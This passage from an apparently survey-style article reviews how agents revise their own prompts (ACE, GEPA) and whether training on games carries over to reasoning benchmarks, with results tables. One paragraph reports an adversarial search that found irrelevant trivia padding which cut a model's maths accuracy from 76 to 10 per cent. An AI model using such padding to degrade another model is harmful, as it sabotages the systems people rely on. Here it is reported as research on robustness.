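Lou and colleagues' website and customer-service results support the method, as do results from ACE and GEPA. Zhang and colleagues tested ACE, which keeps its lessons as a numbered list, on the simulated apps of AppWorld and on two financial tasks, FiNER and Formula. In FiNER, the model labels terms in company filings with one of 139 categories, and in Formula it calculates financial quantities. DeepSeek-V3.1 attempted the tasks, reflected on its attempts and edited the list, so no stronger model supplied the lessons. In the experiment below, ACE built its list by going through the training tasks up to five times before the model attempted new ones.

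| Method | AppWorld | FiNER | Formula |
|---|---|---|---|
| No adaptation | 42.4 | 70.7 | 67.5 |
| GEPA | 46.4 | 73.5 | 71.5 |
| ACE, reflector sees correct answers | 59.4 | 78.3 | 85.5 |
| ACE, reflector doesn't see them | 57.2 | 71.1 | 83.0 |

(The AppWorld figure is the average of four completion rates, and the others are accuracies. All are percentages.)

ACE gained 17 points on AppWorld, and still gained about 15 when its reflector wasn't given the correct answers. In AppWorld the model writes code to operate the apps, and code that fails usually produces an error message. In FiNER the model gets no such signal when it picks the wrong label, and the gain almost disappeared without the correct answers.

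ACE also needed fewer attempts than GEPA on AppWorld, 357 compared with 1,434. ACE still reached 55.1 per cent without a separate reflector and with only one pass through the training tasks, so most of the improvement didn't depend on elaborate reflection.

Agrawal and colleagues tested GEPA on six tasks. For comparison, they trained the weights of the smaller model, Qwen3 8B, with GRPO, a reinforcement learning method. GRPO used 24,000 attempts per task, more than three times as many as GEPA used on any task.

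| Task | Qwen3 8B, before | Qwen3 8B, GRPO | Qwen3 8B, GEPA | GPT-4.1 Mini, before | GPT-4.1 Mini, GEPA |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HotPotQA (questions needing several articles) | 42.3 | 43.3 | 62.3 | 38.0 | 69.0 |
| HoVer (checking claims against sources) | 35.3 | 38.7 | 52.3 | 46.3 | 51.7 |
| PUPA (delegating without revealing private data) | 80.8 | 86.7 | 91.9 | 78.6 | 94.5 |
| IFBench (following precise instructions) | 36.9 | 35.9 | 38.6 | 47.8 | 52.7 |
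| AIME 2025 (competition mathematics) | 27.3 | 38.0 | 32.0 | 49.3 | 59.3 |
| LiveBench-Math | 48.7 | 51.3 | 52.0 | 58.2 | 64.1 |

GEPA beat weight training on every task except AIME. Its largest gains came on HotPotQA, where the system searches once, summarises what it found and searches again. The original instruction for the second search told the model only to produce a query from the question and the summary. GEPA's version tells the model to look for what the first search missed. For example, if the summary gives the population of a small parish but the question is about the wider region, the model should search for the region. A person could have written much of this, so part of the 31-point gain for GPT-4.1 Mini is due to the lack of detail in the original prompt.

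Prompts that GEPA developed with Qwen3 8B also helped a different model, raising GPT-4.1 Mini's average over the six tasks from 53.0 to 62.0 per cent. Prompts developed with GPT-4.1 Mini itself raised it to 65.2 per cent.

A large change in score is not enough to show that a reflector has found a real lesson, because irrelevant text in a prompt can also change the score greatly. Agrawal and colleagues ran GEPA in reverse to find additions that made a model do worse without contradicting the task. A prompt padded with trivia about honey, dolphins and the Nile cut GPT-5 Mini's accuracy on AIME from 76 to 10 per cent.

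### When each task comes only once

GEPA and ACE were run on training tasks before the tests above. In the July 2026 Carnegie Mellon University master's thesis *The Limits of Prompt-Based Self-Improvement in Language Model Agents*, Yusen Hu tested agents that attempted each task only once and had to collect lessons for later tasks.

Hu first tried to make the reflector itself improve. In ordinary ACE, the agent's list of lessons lasts from task to task, but the reflector, which revises the list, keeps no record of how its earlier revisions turned out. Hu built two versions of ACE that gave the reflector this memory, and prepared one of them with retries beforehand. On AppWorld, neither reliably beat the corresponding version without the memory. In an experiment with a smaller model, the version with memory produced a much longer list of lessons and did worse, possibly because nothing limited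 the list's growth.

This is a narrow negative result for meta-learning. AppWorld's tasks are related and use the same apps, so the agent's own lessons may already provide most of the available gain. Lou and colleagues did improve a reflector's instructions, but they were able to replay whole sessions to compare two versions of them.

Hu then tested ACE-style adaptation on Toolathlon, a harder benchmark with more varied tasks and tools. Agents that adapted did not consistently outperform those that didn't. One possible reason is that lessons from one task seldom applied to the next. Another is that the scores were misleading, so Hu audited 74 tasks that agents frequently failed, using an automated procedure to examine the benchmark's internal files and the agents' transcripts. The audit found problems with the benchmark in all 74 tasks, and also evidence of agent mistakes in 35 of them.

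#### How a failed score teaches the wrong lesson

Suppose an agent has to write and save a report, but the marking program checks for a file name that the instructions never mention. The agent writes a correct report and scores zero. The reflector has to explain the zero but finds no mistake in the transcript, so it may attribute the score to the layout or a calculation. It then adds a rule against something the agent did correctly, and the agent follows that rule in later tasks that are marked properly.

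In 39 of Hu's 74 tasks, the audit found no evidence of a mistake by the agent, so a reflector looking for one would probably have invented it. The other 35 are difficult too, because the reflector has to work out whether the agent lost points through its own mistake or through a fault in the benchmark. Testing the reflector's new rule on the same task doesn't help if every attempt at that task scores zero. The rule would have to fail on a sound task before anyone could tell from the score that it was wrong.

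Hu audited tasks that agents often failed, and faulty tasks are more likely to be among them, so the audit doesn't show that most of Toolathlon is faulty. Suppose a benchmark has 1,000 tasks, 100 of them faulty, and agents often fail 90 of the faulty tasks but only 10 of the sound ones. An audit of the 100 frequently failed tasks would find faults in 90 per cent of them, although only 10 per cent of the benchmark is faulty. Agents may also have failed a faulty task for another reason. Auditing tasks that agents usually pass would show how often the procedure finds harmless problems.

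*Aegis* (2025) gives separate evidence that failures depend on the environment as well as the agent. It analysed 142 transcripts from five benchmarks and then changed the environments, for example by making more of their state visible and doing common calculations for the agent. Success rates rose by an average of 6.7 to 12.5 per cent with the same agents and models. Some changes made the tasks easier, so the gain doesn't measure how many of the original failures the environment caused.

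### Training on games and testing on other tasks

To find out whether practice itself carries over, researchers train a model's weights on games and test it on something else. In *SPIRAL*, Liu, Yu and colleagues (2025) trained models by self-play on TicTacToe, a negotiation game and Kuhn Poker, a tiny version of poker with three cards. One model plays both sides. The winner gets a reward of 1 and the loser −1, and the program compares each result with the average for that side:

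*A* = *R* − *b*

Here *R* is the reward and *b* is a running average of the rewards for that role in that game, so a win by the second player counts for more if the first player usually wins. Training on games can also damage abilities outside them. Without this correction, the models gradually stopped reasoning before they moved, and their average on general reasoning tests fell from 44 to 40 per cent.

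With the correction, scores rose on a set of eight benchmarks in mathematics, science and general knowledge. For comparison, Liu and colleagues also trained each model to imitate 25,000 games played by a stronger model.

| Model | Before training (%) | After imitation (%) | After self-play (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B-Base | 34.0 | 39.7 | 44.5 |
| Qwen3-8B-Base | 39.5 | 46.1 | 49.6 |
| Octothinker-8B-Base | 25.8 | 27.0 | 33.8 |
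| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 23.9 | 25.0 | 25.9 |
| DeepSeek-Distill-Qwen-7B | 60.4 | 58.3 | 61.8 |

The first three are base models, which have learned to continue text but have had little or no training in answering requests. They gained 8 to 10.5 points. The last two, which had already received further training, gained only 2.0 and 1.4. Any model in use today has had such training, so the smaller gains are the better guide to what games might add.

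*lmgame-Bench* reports a more uneven pattern. Its researchers trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on small versions of either Sokoban or Tetris.

| Test | Before (%) | After Sokoban (%) | After Tetris (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| BlocksWorld in words | 64.7 | 64.1 | 66.2 |
| BlocksWorld, one-dimensional | 17.9 | 32.7 | 21.5 |
| BlocksWorld, two-dimensional | 9.0 | 29.5 | 15.2 |
| WebShop | 7.0 | 19.1 | 13.4 |
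| GSM8K (school arithmetic) | 89.5 | 89.0 | 89.0 |
| BIRD (database queries) | 25.0 | 17.5 | 19.8 |

Practice on Sokoban more than tripled the model's score on two-dimensional block puzzles but didn't improve its score on the same kind of puzzle in words. The model may have become better at reading positions laid out in space, since better planning in general should have improved both scores. Arithmetic didn't improve, and database queries got worse.

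A later experiment used many more games. In *GlyphBench*, Creus Castanyer, Côté and colleagues (2026) trained one copy of Qwen3.5-4B on 100 tasks, including arcade games, mazes and dungeon rooms, all drawn as grids of characters. They trained a second copy on 100 mathematics problems and a third on 100 programming problems. They tested the three copies and the untrained model on Reasoning Gym, a collection of problems in algebra, logic, geometry and other fields. The untrained model solved 56.0 per cent of the problems, the copy trained on code 59.0, the copy trained on mathematics 62.3 and the copy trained on games 63.5.

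Training on games beat training on mathematics by a small margin when the model could write up to about 32,000 tokens per answer, but training on mathematics was ahead at limits of 2,000 and 8,000. The comparison favours games, because each game can produce endless new positions, while the mathematics training reused the same 100 problems. Creus Castanyer and colleagues trained only one model of each kind, so a second run could reverse the order.

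The gain over the untrained model is much larger but did not extend to every kind of work. On competition mathematics, the score was 78.6 per cent before training on games and 78.4 after. On SWE-bench Verified, which tests repairs to real software, the score fell from 9.6 to 7.2 per cent, and on a harder set of repairs it rose from 8.0 to 8.9. Either change could be due to chance.

Training on puzzles may help more with mathematics that the model can barely do. *When RL Suppresses Its Own Vocabulary* (2026) describes a 7-billion-weight model trained only on logic puzzles. The share of hard olympiad problems it solved at least once in 32 tries rose from 16 to 36 per cent. Allowing 32 tries makes rare successes look common. If all the problems were equally hard, the chance of solving one in a single try would have risen only from about 0.5 to 1.4 per cent.

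Transfer in the opposite direction is also limited. In *Scaling Behaviors of LLM Reinforcement Learning Post-Training* (2025), training on mathematics helped with other mathematics but much less with code, science and logic. The largest models got worse at a logic puzzle. *How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning* (2026) says the extent of transfer from reinforcement learning is still "actively debated".

### Better planning, or better-finished answers?

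A model can score higher because it reasons better, or because it now finishes its answer and puts it where the marking program checks for it. Reinforcement learning on almost any task with a fixed answer format could teach a model to finish and place its answers correctly.

The game results in *SPIRAL* suggest that the base model was failing to make valid moves. Against Gemini 2.0 Flash, Qwen3-4B-Base won 17.5 per cent of its TicTacToe games, fewer than a player that moved at random, and 0.2 per cent of its Pig Dice games. After training on any one of the three games, none of which was Pig Dice, it won about 98 per cent of its Pig Dice games. An instruction-trained model without any of this practice also won about 98 per cent. Better planning is unlikely to explain such a jump in a dice game.

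Format can't easily explain the whole result on the eight benchmarks, though. Imitating expert games should also teach a model to finish its answers, yet self-play added another 4.8 points for Qwen3-4B-Base. The choice of opponent also mattered, since training against one that moved at random made the model collapse, and fixed opponents helped less than self-play.

Liu and colleagues think that habits of reasoning carry over. They had GPT-4.1 label the reasoning in game transcripts and mathematics solutions. Among those from late in training, it found case-by-case analysis in 72 per cent of transcripts and 71 per cent of solutions, and expected-value calculations in 78 per cent of transcripts but only 28 per cent of solutions. This evidence is suggestive, but case-by-case analysis is common in mathematics anyway, and a habit can become more common while scores rise for another reason.

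A simpler explanation for the 7.4-point gain in *GlyphBench* is that fewer answers hit the limit of 32,000 tokens. The untrained model hit it in 22.6 per cent of its answers, and the model trained on games in only 6.5 per cent. If about half of the additional 16 per cent of answers that finished were correct, that alone would account for the gain. On competition mathematics, where the limit was twice as high, training on games brought no gain. Reaching a correct answer in fewer tokens is still a useful skill, even if it isn't planning. Training on mathematics and code also made answers less likely to hit the limit, so this effect isn't specific to games.

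Longer reasoning doesn't explain the gains in either study. The average answer in Reasoning Gym shrank from about 12,100 tokens to 7,700 after training on games. In *SPIRAL*, responses stayed roughly the same length while scores rose.

A good control for format learning is to test on problems where the untrained model already formats its answers correctly. *Counterexample Generation via Per-Theorem Symbolic Verifiers* (2026), which trains on mathematical counterexamples rather than games, uses GSM8K for this purpose. Reinforcement learning raised accuracy there from 83 to 88 per cent, while imitation did not improve it. In *lmgame-Bench*, practice on Sokoban or Tetris didn't help on GSM8K. It did help on WebShop, but that gain is harder to interpret because the researchers used the same style of prompt in training and testing, so the model had practised the format as well as the games.

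### What makes a lesson travel

The clearest difference between the cases where prompt revision worked and those where it didn't is how much the tasks had in common. ACE helped when successive tasks used the same apps, but similar adaptation brought no consistent gain on Toolathlon, where the tools are more varied. A lack of overlap may also explain why Shalev and colleagues found modest transfer from MiniHack to household chores.

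Feedback helps most when it identifies the cause of a failure. Agrawal and colleagues used GEPA to improve programs for a specialised AMD processor. They used the compiler's error messages to choose which pages of the technical manual the reflector read, which would not have been possible with only a score of zero. GPT-4o's programs used an average of 4.3 per cent of the processor's capacity for vector calculations without GEPA and 30.5 per cent with it. A single prompt from the search was enough to reach 26.9 per cent.

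Lessons also transfer better as procedures than as facts about one task. "Search for what the first search missed" applies to questions about parishes, songs and albums, whereas the sum of one customer's orders helps only with that customer. The same distinction appears when models learn through changes to their weights. *Not All Reasoning Generalizes* (2026) compares two models trained on artificial reasoning tasks and then tested on mathematics. One transferred a better general approach, such as keeping track of every divisor of a number, and did better on the five harder tests, while the other was more reliable at long mechanical calculations and did better on the easier one. The researchers conclude that the general approach transfers but that carrying it out still takes practice in the new field.

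Facts are still worth keeping if the agent will need them again. Much of what ACE stores for AppWorld is detail about particular apps, which helps only in later tasks that use those apps. For HotPotQA, by contrast, Zhang and colleagues expect that short advice on finding and combining evidence will often work better than a long list. A reflector therefore has to predict which parts of a task will come up again, and it can't learn that from a single transcript.
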